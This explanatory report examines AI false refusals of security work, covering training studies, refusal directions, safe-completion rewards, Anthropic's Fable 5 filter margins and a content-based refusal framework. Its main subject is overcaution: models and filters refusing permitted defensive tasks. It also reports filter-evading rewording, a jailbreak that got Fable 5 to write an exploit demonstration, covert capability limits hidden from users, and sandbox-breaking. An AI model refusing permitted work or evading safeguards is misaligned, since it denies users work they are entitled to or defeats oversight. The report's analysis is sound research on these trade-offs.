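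| Refusals in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless XSTest prompts answered | Llama: harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B: harmless XSTest prompts answered | Mistral: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Generic explanation | 66% | 2% | 69% | 3% |
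| Explanation naming the problem | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

The harmful requests in the table come from a test called MaliciousInstruct. Leaving out the stock sentence lowered the safety score on that test by a few points, but disguised attacks succeeded about as often with explanations alone as with full refusals.

Kim and Kim argue that because the stock refusal sentence is the same for every harmful request, a model can learn to produce it whenever the wording is alarming, without connecting it to what the user wants. When asked how to blow up a balloon, their Llama model trained on full refusals apologised and declined to explain, while the version trained on explanations alone gave the steps.

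The position of the sentence also matters. When Kim and Kim moved it from the start of the training answers to the end, Llama answered 60% of the harmless XSTest prompts instead of 39%. A likely reason is that a model writes its answer one piece at a time, so if it has learned to open with an apology, it starts a refusal before it has written anything about the request. Kim and Kim counted partial answers as failures to answer, and they used small models with far less safety data than commercial developers use, so their percentages are best read as a comparison between kinds of training data.

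### Whether false refusals have their own place in the model

At any moment while a model processes a request, its activations form a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in this space largely controls refusal. Suppressing it made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. On this account, a model refuses a harmless request when something in the wording moves the activations far enough in that direction.

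In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found that many related directions in a model's activations can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found the same year that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. For example, a model may comply with a disguised attack while still representing the request as harmful. If the two can differ in this way, a model might also refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

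Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied false refusals in Llama 3.1 8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They gave the model harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of the question "How to kill a person?" or translating a question about making chlorine gas. The average direction of the false refusals overlapped only partly with the general refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The direction of the false refusals also varied by task, whereas justified refusals had much the same direction whatever the request.

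When the researchers weakened the general direction, false refusals fell from 55% to 25%, but justified ones fell further, from 65% to 20%. An adjustment tailored to each job was more precise. It eliminated false refusals but still reduced justified ones by more than half, to 30%.

The evidence for security work is limited. Maskey and colleagues' main comparison uses 48 false refusals, 28 in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis. Their one security-related task, decoding simple ciphers, produced none. If false refusals vary by task, a developer who fixes them in translation may still have to fix them separately in malware analysis.

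### Adding harmless look-alikes

If harmful examples teach a model to refuse requests that share their harmless features, one remedy is to train it to answer harmless requests with those features. Xue and colleagues replaced the roughly 22,000 general-purpose examples with 248 harmless rewrites of their harmful training requests. The Llama 3 model's refusals of school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, and refusals of the hardest prompts in OR-Bench fell from almost 100% to 59%.

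However, the model also refused fewer harmful requests. On one set, the share it did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Xue and colleagues write that their method makes needless refusals rarer than they were before safety training, but this is not true of their own results on OR-Bench, where the model refused only 17% of requests before that training.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *FalseReject*, a larger collection of about 16,000 harmless prompts in 44 categories. They had one model write prompts that sound harmful and a second judge whether they really were. They kept a prompt only if at least one of several other models refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. People then reviewed the 1,100 prompts set aside for testing.

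The selection of prompts makes FalseReject a hard test. The same models refused an average of 40% of prompts on FalseReject and 12% on XSTest. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each fully answered fewer than half of the FalseReject test prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 88%. Larger models did not generally do better. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters answered 78% and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion answered 56%, which suggests that needless refusals come more from how a developer trains a model than from a lack of ability.

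Zhang and colleagues mixed 1,300 FalseReject examples into 12,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned several small models. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 57% to 99% on the FalseReject test and from 45% to 65% on the hard OR-Bench prompts. Its safety and general ability did not measurably decline. The smaller gain on OR-Bench better indicates how the training would affect responses to other prompts, because the FalseReject training and test prompts came from the same process.

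These scores also count safe partial answers as successes. The training answers separate the safe and unsafe readings of a request, explain the safe one and warn about the other. An analyst asking about a piece of malware might get the explanation she wanted with a warning she doesn't need, or only part of that explanation, and either reply would raise the score. The main results combine all 44 categories, so they don't show how much the training helps with security requests.

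### Reasoning about a written policy

Another remedy is to have the model consult the rules before it answers. OpenAI used this approach, called deliberative alignment, for its reasoning models o1 and o3. The company gives a model a request along with the written policy for that type of harm, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model checks the answers, and OpenAI discards the unsafe ones. It then trains the new model on the remaining examples, with the policy text removed from the requests, so that the model learns to apply the policy from memory.

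In principle, a reasoning model can notice that a request only sounds forbidden, but the evidence that it refuses less is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' test, o1 answered substantially fewer of the harmless FalseReject prompts than the average non-reasoning model. OpenAI also tried o3 on its question about igniting fireworks. The model gave full calculations for the firing circuit when the request was neutrally worded, but refused when a request for the same calculations began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". In its reasoning, o3 cited the policy on weapons instructions and concluded that it had to refuse. Although it reasoned about the policy, the policy still allowed it only to refuse or comply.

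Reasoning did help models that refused too little. Llama 3 8B, trained only on general reasoning problems, handled 17% of one set of harmful requests safely. After Zhang and colleagues added FalseReject examples with written reasoning about the safe and unsafe readings of each request, it handled all of them safely, and its score on the hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 98% to 100%. But a safe partial answer counts as a success on both harmful and harmless requests, so a model that gave only cautious, incomplete answers could also score 100% on both.

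### Judging the answer instead of the request

With GPT-5, OpenAI kept the reasoning step and changed what it rewards. In "safe completion" training, one grader scores how safe an answer is under the policy, s, and another scores how helpful it is, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is their product:

r = h × s

A dangerous answer scores zero no matter how helpful it is. An answer that doesn't do what the user asked can still score well on helpfulness if it offers useful alternatives, but a curt refusal gets a low score even if it is safe.

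An analyst might upload a suspicious file and write "explain how this malware stays on the machine after a restart". Under a refuse-or-comply rule, the model may refuse because the wording resembles requests from people who write malware. If it decides instead that she is harmless, it complies, and the rule sets no limit on what the answer contains. The model could then also rewrite the malware's code to make it harder for security software to detect.

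Under the answer-based rule, training favours whichever answer earns the highest reward. The scores below are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Possible answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with malware." | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| General advice to disconnect the machine and run a virus scan | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Names the scheduled task that restarts the program and explains how to remove it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
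| The same explanation, plus a version of the code that is harder to detect | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The third answer gets the highest reward, and it gives the analyst what she needs without improving the malware. But if the safety grader gave that answer only 0.40 for safety, its reward would fall to 0.38. The general advice would then get the highest reward, and the model would learn to over-block by giving vague answers.

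OpenAI's new policy could lead models to refuse harmless requests. Its test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier, and two of the factors are step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting, both of which people need when cleaning an infected computer. The request itself also still matters, because the model must refuse a user who states a harmful aim even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

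OpenAI trained two models that matched except that one was trained with refusals and the other with safe completions. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, some harmless and some not. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. On dual-use requests, an automated grader rated GPT-5's answers safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's, though those two models also differ in many other ways.

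Helpfulness rose most for malicious requests, where the model now offered safe alternatives instead of a bare refusal. When automated graders scored the two matching models on a scale of 1 to 4, the gain was more than a full point for malicious requests and small for harmless and dual-use ones. Some defenders may have benefited from the larger gain, because OpenAI says its classifier labelled some arguably dual-use requests as malicious.

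The automated helpfulness scores cover only answers that the graders judged safe, so they don't measure what an honest user loses when the new model withholds details that the old one would have given. The human comparisons aren't limited in this way, and safe completions still did better in them. The new method also gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though OpenAI considers these answers likely to be less severe.

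OpenAI includes cybersecurity in its illicit category and gives no separate result for it. The closest result is for 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, another dual-use subject. On those prompts, the safe-completion model was as safe as its counterpart and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

### False refusal rates in recent system cards

The most useful recent figures on harmless security requests come from Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026), its report on the abilities and safety tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two share one underlying model, which Anthropic tested in its programming agent, Claude Code, sending each of 61 malicious and 61 permitted requests ten times. The permitted requests included running network-mapping tools, testing websites for weaknesses and interpreting penetration test results.

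| Model | Permitted requests not completed | Malicious requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.3% | 16.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.1% | 9.3% |

Mythos 5.1 failed about 10 of 610 attempts at permitted requests, or 1.6%. A single request that failed all ten times could account for that figure. Anthropic measured success, and some failures may have had causes other than refusal, so the false refusal rate can't be much higher than 1.6%.

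Some models separate permitted requests from malicious ones better than others. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests equally often, but Mythos 5 failed on only a third as many permitted ones. Other results look more like a trade-off, in which a developer reduces one error by accepting more of the other. Opus 5 completed the most permitted requests but refused the fewest malicious ones, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more of the permitted ones.

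Anthropic also tested harmless requests on sensitive subjects across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds a system prompt. It responded safely to 94.7% of harmful requests through the API and 99.5% on the website. If harmless and harmful requests are equally common, the system prompt prevented far more harmful answers than it caused false refusals.

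OpenAI and Google publish less on this question. OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models and can create friction for harmless users, but these statements don't include a false refusal rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card describes unjustified refusals as "low" and reports its safety results as changes from an earlier model.

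Anthropic ran its tests without the filters that surround the public version of Fable 5.1, so the low refusal rates reflect only the model's training. The tests also predate Claude Opus 5.5, whose refusals in Saebo and colleagues' November test came almost entirely from filters.

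## Filters outside the model: safety margins, base rates and fallback

Saebo and colleagues found in November 2026 that when a hosted model refuses security work, the cause is often a filter rather than the model's own training. A provider can make such a filter stricter or looser by changing a single number.

### Scores and thresholds

A safety classifier reads a request or an answer and scores how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. The provider picks a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff write a "constitution" of rules about what the company's biology classifier should block and allow, develop training examples from it and train the classifier on them.

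Suppose a classifier gives a request for ransomware a score of 0.98, a request for a working exploit 0.85, "find the vulnerabilities in this code" 0.50 and "why does this login page crash?" 0.05. A threshold of 0.7 blocks the first two, but an attacker can get past it by rewording the exploit request until it scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.3 blocks the reworded request, but it also blocks a programmer who wants to find the vulnerabilities in her own code.

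Moving the threshold therefore always reduces one type of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the provider needs a classifier whose scores for attackers and defenders overlap less.

Anthropic deliberately sets its filter thresholds low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the safety margin. One reason for the margin is that many jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the margin is wide, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter may get the attacker only an answer that was harmless anyway.

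### Why most blocks can be wrong

If malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will block more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which one in a thousand is malicious, and its classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It will block 990 malicious requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

malicious requests blocked: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
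harmless requests blocked: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
share of blocks that are wrong: 9,990 / (990 + 9,990) ≈ 91%

The share of blocks that are wrong depends heavily on how common malicious requests are assumed to be. If one request in a hundred is malicious, half of the blocks are wrong, but if only one in ten thousand is, 99% are wrong.

In this example, the filter still blocks only 1% of harmless requests, but that is an average over all users. A classifier for cyber misuse is unlikely to flag a recipe. If 2% of the harmless requests concern security and all the false alarms fall on them, the filter blocks 9,990 of those 19,980 requests, or half. A provider could truthfully report a 1% false alarm rate while security staff found the model close to unusable.

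Providers seldom publish real figures of this kind. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports some for a method that Anthropic uses to monitor conversations. After each response, the system asks Claude to assess the conversation's safety and rate how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, about 93% of the flags would be wrong.

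Those errors do less harm than wrong blocks, because Claude has already answered by the time the assessment is made. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't withhold anything from the user. However, any harmful answer has also been sent before the assessment. The method has still proved useful against repeated misuse, and since June Anthropic has used it to find large-scale abuse that its other methods had missed.

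### When a wrong block is worth it

Whether 9,990 wrong blocks are too many depends on what they cost and what they prevent. The calculation that showed when training should favour refusal applies to filters too. If p is the probability that a request is malicious, B the benefit lost by blocking a harmless request, and H the harm done by letting a malicious one through, blocking is cheaper when

p > B / (B + H)

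If H is a thousand times B, blocking is the better choice once p exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A provider that weighs them this way should therefore block a request that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless.

The table applies this to the million requests above, with three invented filter settings and H equal to 1,000B.

| Setting | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost, in units of B |
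|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Narrow: catches 90% of attacks, flags 0.1% of harmless requests | 100 | 999 | 100,999 |
| Middle: catches 99%, flags 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 19,990 |
| Wide: catches 99.9%, flags 10% | 1 | 99,900 | 100,900 |
| Block everything | 0 | 999,000 | 999,000 |

The middle setting is the best of the five, even though 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Going from middle to wide would stop 9 more attacks but block 89,910 more harmless requests. Each additional request blocked has only a 0.01% chance of being malicious, below the 0.1% at which blocking is worthwhile. But if H were 10,000 times B, the wide setting would be slightly better, and a provider would be right, by its own values, to block one harmless request in ten, so over-blocking can be a deliberate choice rather than a fault in the classifier.

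The formula is only as reliable as its estimates, and nobody knows H precisely. The losses also fall on different people, since the blocked user loses B while the victims of an attack bear most of H. The provider has its own reasons to avoid losing customers and attracting bad publicity.

Attackers can also try again. If each rewording of a request had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider may notice an account that repeatedly trips its filter, but retries still raise the chance of a missed attack above 1%, which is a reason for a wider margin.

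One argument for a narrower margin is that H should include only harm the attacker couldn't have done without the model. Anthropic uses this idea in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. One of its examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating. By the same reasoning, a filter that blocks what any free tool can do inconveniences defenders and does almost nothing to stop attackers.

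### Fable 5's wide margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safety margin "much larger than in any prior launch". The month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It knew the wider margin would frustrate users but accepted this to make the model's other abilities widely available. It blocked almost every biology query, because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

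After the model's return in July, Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, command-and-control, evading security software, phishing that delivers malware | Aim to block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, guessing or stealing passwords, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Aim to block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
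| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, dark-web research, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart, security training | Aim to allow, with some false alarms in the safety margin |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software to test whether it works. It prohibits these techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders. The line between high-risk and low-risk searches for flaws depends on what other companies' models can do, so it should move as those models improve.

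These classifiers do not cover fraud without malware or other cyber context, although separate ones cover some related subjects. Asking Fable 5 about a suspicious road-toll text should therefore not trigger the cyber filter if it works as intended.

In Anthropic's own tests, which included no attempts to evade the safeguards, the filter kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. Likewise, the model refused every attack exercise in Kassianik and colleagues' test. In over 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

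At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false refusal rate. It also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as cybersecurity. Because it is an average over all users, it doesn't measure how often malware analysts triggered the safeguards.

A session can also range from one question to an agent's full day of work. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that a long agent run gives the classifier hundreds of chances to trigger. If each step had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a run of 300 steps would have a 26% chance of at least one.

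A much smaller figure, 0.03% of traffic, also circulated in June, but it was for a different safeguard. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had planned to weaken the model's answers to requests about developing frontier AI without telling users. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and decided to make this safeguard visible.

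### The complaints of June 2026

Security researchers objected within days. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force complained that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo told TechCrunch that "if you ask it to write secure code", Fable treats the request as cybersecurity work and switches the user to a weaker model. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese account of the same complaints, adds that another researcher triggered the filter by asking for a code review.

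These anecdotes come from people who had been blocked, so they can't establish how often false refusals occur. But they do show refusals that were false by Anthropic's own standard, since its list of benign uses includes secure coding and news about cyber activity.

AIChief reports that Suiche thought the filter worked largely from keywords. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems trained to tell the four categories apart. Such a classifier doesn't use a keyword list, but it can behave as if it did when words such as "secure" and "vulnerability" appear mostly in the examples it learned to block. Testing the filter with pairs of requests that differ only in those words would help show whether this happens.

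Anthropic hadn't answered the complaints when TechCrunch published them, but it told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and working to improve. Before the launch, Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, had told Fortune that some benign requests would be blocked at first and that Anthropic wanted to make the model available safely as soon as it could. A spokesperson quoted in Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) said it had been necessary to be "overly conservative", though this referred to biology. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

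Suiche himself found the caution understandable so early, and preferred a filter that starts strict and loosens to one that starts too loose. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that some cyber experts doubted whether the guardrails were sufficient.

### The suspension and the July classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using either model. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

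The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic reviewed the report and found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could also identify the vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration too. The technique would therefore score low for capability gain on Anthropic's draft scale.

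Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. She argued that any fix that blocked them would make the model less useful to defenders.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. As Moussouris had predicted, the change hurt defenders, because the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

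This change is hard to justify on the calculation alone. The new classifier wrongly blocked more requests in order to stop behaviour that attackers could get from other models, so H was close to zero. But Anthropic was also trying to settle a dispute that had made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone, and a stricter filter on some coding requests was less harmful to users than not having the model.

### What fallback changes

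When Fable 5's cyber classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 normally answers it and the user sees a notice. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 with fallback ranked first on Artificial Analysis' general intelligence index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. That gap gives some idea of how much weaker Opus 4.8 is on ordinary tasks. Users may lose nothing on some defensive work, since Opus 4.8 scored higher than Fable 5 on Kassianik and colleagues' questions about searching a victim's logs.

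Fallback lowers B, since a blocked user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. If the weaker answer is worth 90% of the stronger one, B falls to a tenth and the threshold at which blocking is worthwhile drops to about 0.01%. In the table of filter settings, the total loss is then 10,990 in the original units for the wide setting and 10,999 for the middle one, so the provider has a slight reason to flag ten times as many harmless requests. This calculation leaves out what an attacker gets from the weaker model, which reduces the benefit of blocking. But it may explain why a provider with a good fallback would tolerate a broad filter.

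Filters can also make a model less useful to people who aren't doing security work. In September 2026 Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with and without the stricter safeguards, respectively. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards in a footnote, although the tasks had no cyber content. Because the underlying model is the same, the gap is an unusually clean measurement of the filter's effect.

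Fallback also does little for people whose work is in the high-risk category. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber filters, so if Fable 5 blocks a request for an exploit, Opus 4.8 presumably will too.

### What Opus and Sonnet block

The filters on Anthropic's other models cover less. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed two categories that the company blocked by default:

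- prohibited use, such as stealing data in bulk or writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or developing offensive tools

Verified defenders can have the second block relaxed, but not the first. Low-risk dual use is not on the list. Anthropic says anyone can use its generally available models to review code for security, find vulnerabilities in their own source code, patch known issues and sort alerts, but warns that malware analysis and checking whether an exploit works may still trigger a block.

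The filters sometimes exceed those limits. In Saebo and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5 left 34 of the 73 safe requests unanswered. Fifty of the 73 asked only for an explanation of a flaw. The other 23 asked for a demonstration of limited use to an attacker, which Anthropic might count as exploit work. Even if the filter blocked all 23, at least 11 of the 50 requests for an explanation also went unanswered, although Anthropic seems to let everyone ask for an explanation of a flaw in code they supply.

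### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic began narrowing the margins in August, starting with biology. Staff consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the benign uses in detail, and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, so the drop seems to have come mostly from a better classifier rather than a higher threshold.

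Cybersecurity followed with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Customers had been pressing for fewer interventions. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the company's users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

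Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Pogorelec reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in these two groups, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three quarters of blocks on Fable 5.1, though the rounded percentages allow a wide range.

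If both 60% reductions applied to the same person's work, that person would now get 84% fewer cyber blocks than on Fable 5. Many people will have seen a smaller drop, because the September figure held only for some users.

A fall in blocks is an improvement only if the filter still catches attacks, since a provider could get the same fall by raising the threshold. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If so, nearly all of the blocks it removed were false. In the example of a million requests, cutting the 10,980 blocks by 60% while still stopping 990 attacks would reduce the number of harmless requests blocked from 9,990 to 3,402, which is still more than three quarters of the remaining blocks.

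Even after the updates, Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing and exploit generation as high-risk work and routes those requests to Opus 4.8. Testers who mainly do this work have gained little from the narrower margin and need verified access instead.

### OpenAI's and Google's filters

OpenAI also filters cyber requests and relaxes the filter for vetted users, but it has published less about where the boundary lies. It reported a tenfold increase in blocking for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this can't be compared with Anthropic's share of sessions because it doesn't show how often users are blocked.

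The closest comparison is a July 2026 test by Kassianik and colleagues. Sol refused almost as many attack exercises as Fable 5 but none of the defence questions, while Fable 5 refused only 5 attempts at the defence questions. This suggests that OpenAI's strongest filter interfered less with log analysis than Anthropic's, but the difference is small and the counts don't separate refusals caused by the filters from those caused by the models' own training.

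Google does not appear to have published a comparable description of its cyber filters or how often they trigger. In Jones and colleagues' test with practice servers, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far less often than the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but lighter filtering or different training could explain that.

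## Telling defenders from attackers: stated purpose, content and identity

To block fewer defenders without letting more attackers through, a provider needs evidence about who sent a dual-use request and why. It can consider the purpose the user gives, what the request asks for, and who the user is.

Evidence helps only if one group produces it more often than the other. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

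odds of an attacker after the evidence = odds before × (share of attackers who show it / share of defenders who show it)

If a tenth of attackers and a tenth of defenders say their request is for a security audit, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and the statement doesn't help the provider tell the groups apart.

### Stated purpose

Whether an exploit does good or harm depends on what the user does with it, and the user knows that better than anyone. Asking about purpose only helps if users tell the truth, though, and an attacker can type "I'm on the security team" as easily as a defender can. If attackers learn that the phrase works, they may use it more often than defenders, many of whom just ask their question. Honest defenders who explained themselves would then look more suspicious than if they hadn't. Models also react unevenly to such claims, as the tests with stated roles showed.

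An admission of bad intent is much better evidence than a claim of good intent, because defenders have no reason to make one. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from users with its highest level of access. This rule hardly affects defenders, but it stops only attackers who are careless enough to reveal their intent.

Some models seem to rely heavily on such admissions. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy them and delete the last day's access logs. The versions differed only in their opening words, and all three models refused one and complied with the other.

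The refused version apparently opened with a malicious purpose, so refusing it was reasonable. The other result is more worrying, because security experts judged that the task itself included core steps in stealing credentials. This single pair of requests doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Content, and Irregular's five dimensions

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, conclude that a refusal should depend on a request's technical content. The provider can always see the content, and it largely determines what an answer would let someone do. But this approach assumes that harmful and harmless requests look different. A defender and an attacker may both write "find vulnerabilities in my code", and the provider then can't tell them apart from the text.

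Linder and colleagues rate each request on five dimensions to compare the harm an answer could do with the good it does for defenders who ask the same thing. Their framework, published in February 2026 and partly funded by the UK AI Security Institute, doesn't involve guessing whether the person asking is an attacker or a defender.

| Dimension | What it measures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied fully | None or almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or near-full automation |
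| Offensive risk | The likelihood and severity of harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that a correct answer would demonstrate | Non-expert, apprentice (1–3 years' experience), practitioner (3–10), expert (over 10) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
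| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Extremely rare or never, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

They illustrate the first dimension with a ladder of requests about a private codebase written in Python:

1. Check the code for syntax errors and unused imports. This contributes nothing to an attack.
2. Scan it for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious web security flaws. The contribution is minimal, because the model finds openings but provides no way to use them.
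3. Scan it and write an exploit for anything found. The contribution is meaningful, because the model does the main technical work and leaves the attacker to find a victim.
4. Do all of this, then find targets with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and run the exploits against them. This is full or near-full automation.

The owner of the code could reasonably send any of the first three requests, including the third, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Only the fourth clearly involves other people's systems. An attacker who had stolen the code could also send the first three, and his requests would get the same ratings on the ladder as the owner's.

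### From ratings to a decision

The other dimensions determine how much the contribution matters. In outline, the framework compares two quantities:

offensive utility: how much the answer raises an attacker's chance of success, combined with the harm if he succeeds
defensive value: how much the answer helps a defender, combined with how often defenders need it

The model's contribution to a task and the task's complexity together indicate how much an answer improves an attacker's chances. An attacker gains little if the model does all of a job that a novice could do, but may gain a lot if it does part of a job that normally takes ten years' experience. Help with complex tasks is also more valuable to defenders, because it lets less experienced ones do work they otherwise could not. Refusing all difficult requests would therefore block some of the most valuable defensive answers.

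The levels allow 1,600 combinations of ratings (4 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 5), and a refusal policy has to specify whether to answer or refuse each one. Linder and colleagues sketch three policies as decision trees, without recommending any. The most restrictive uses only two dimensions and allows requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The table gives some of their worked cases.

| Request or ratings | Permissive policy | Stricter policy | Most restrictive policy |
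|---|---|---|---|
| Review the settings that direct a company's web and email traffic, and suggest safer ones | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about traffic to certain addresses | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Meaningful contribution, medium risk, apprentice level, significant benefit, quite common | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| The same, but quite uncommon | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
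| Meaningful contribution, high risk, expert level, negligible benefit, quite uncommon | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The most restrictive policy refuses the first request because its risk is medium, although the request contributes almost nothing to an attack. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many useful defensive requests. The permissive policy makes the opposite mistake in the second row. It would help silence alarms, which an intruder would want to do before copying data out.

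The third and fourth rows differ only in how often honest users make the request, and that alone changes the stricter policy's decision. Yet frequency is one of the least reliable ratings. The researchers call it highly subjective, because experts judge from the workplaces they know, and recommend using data on real requests instead.

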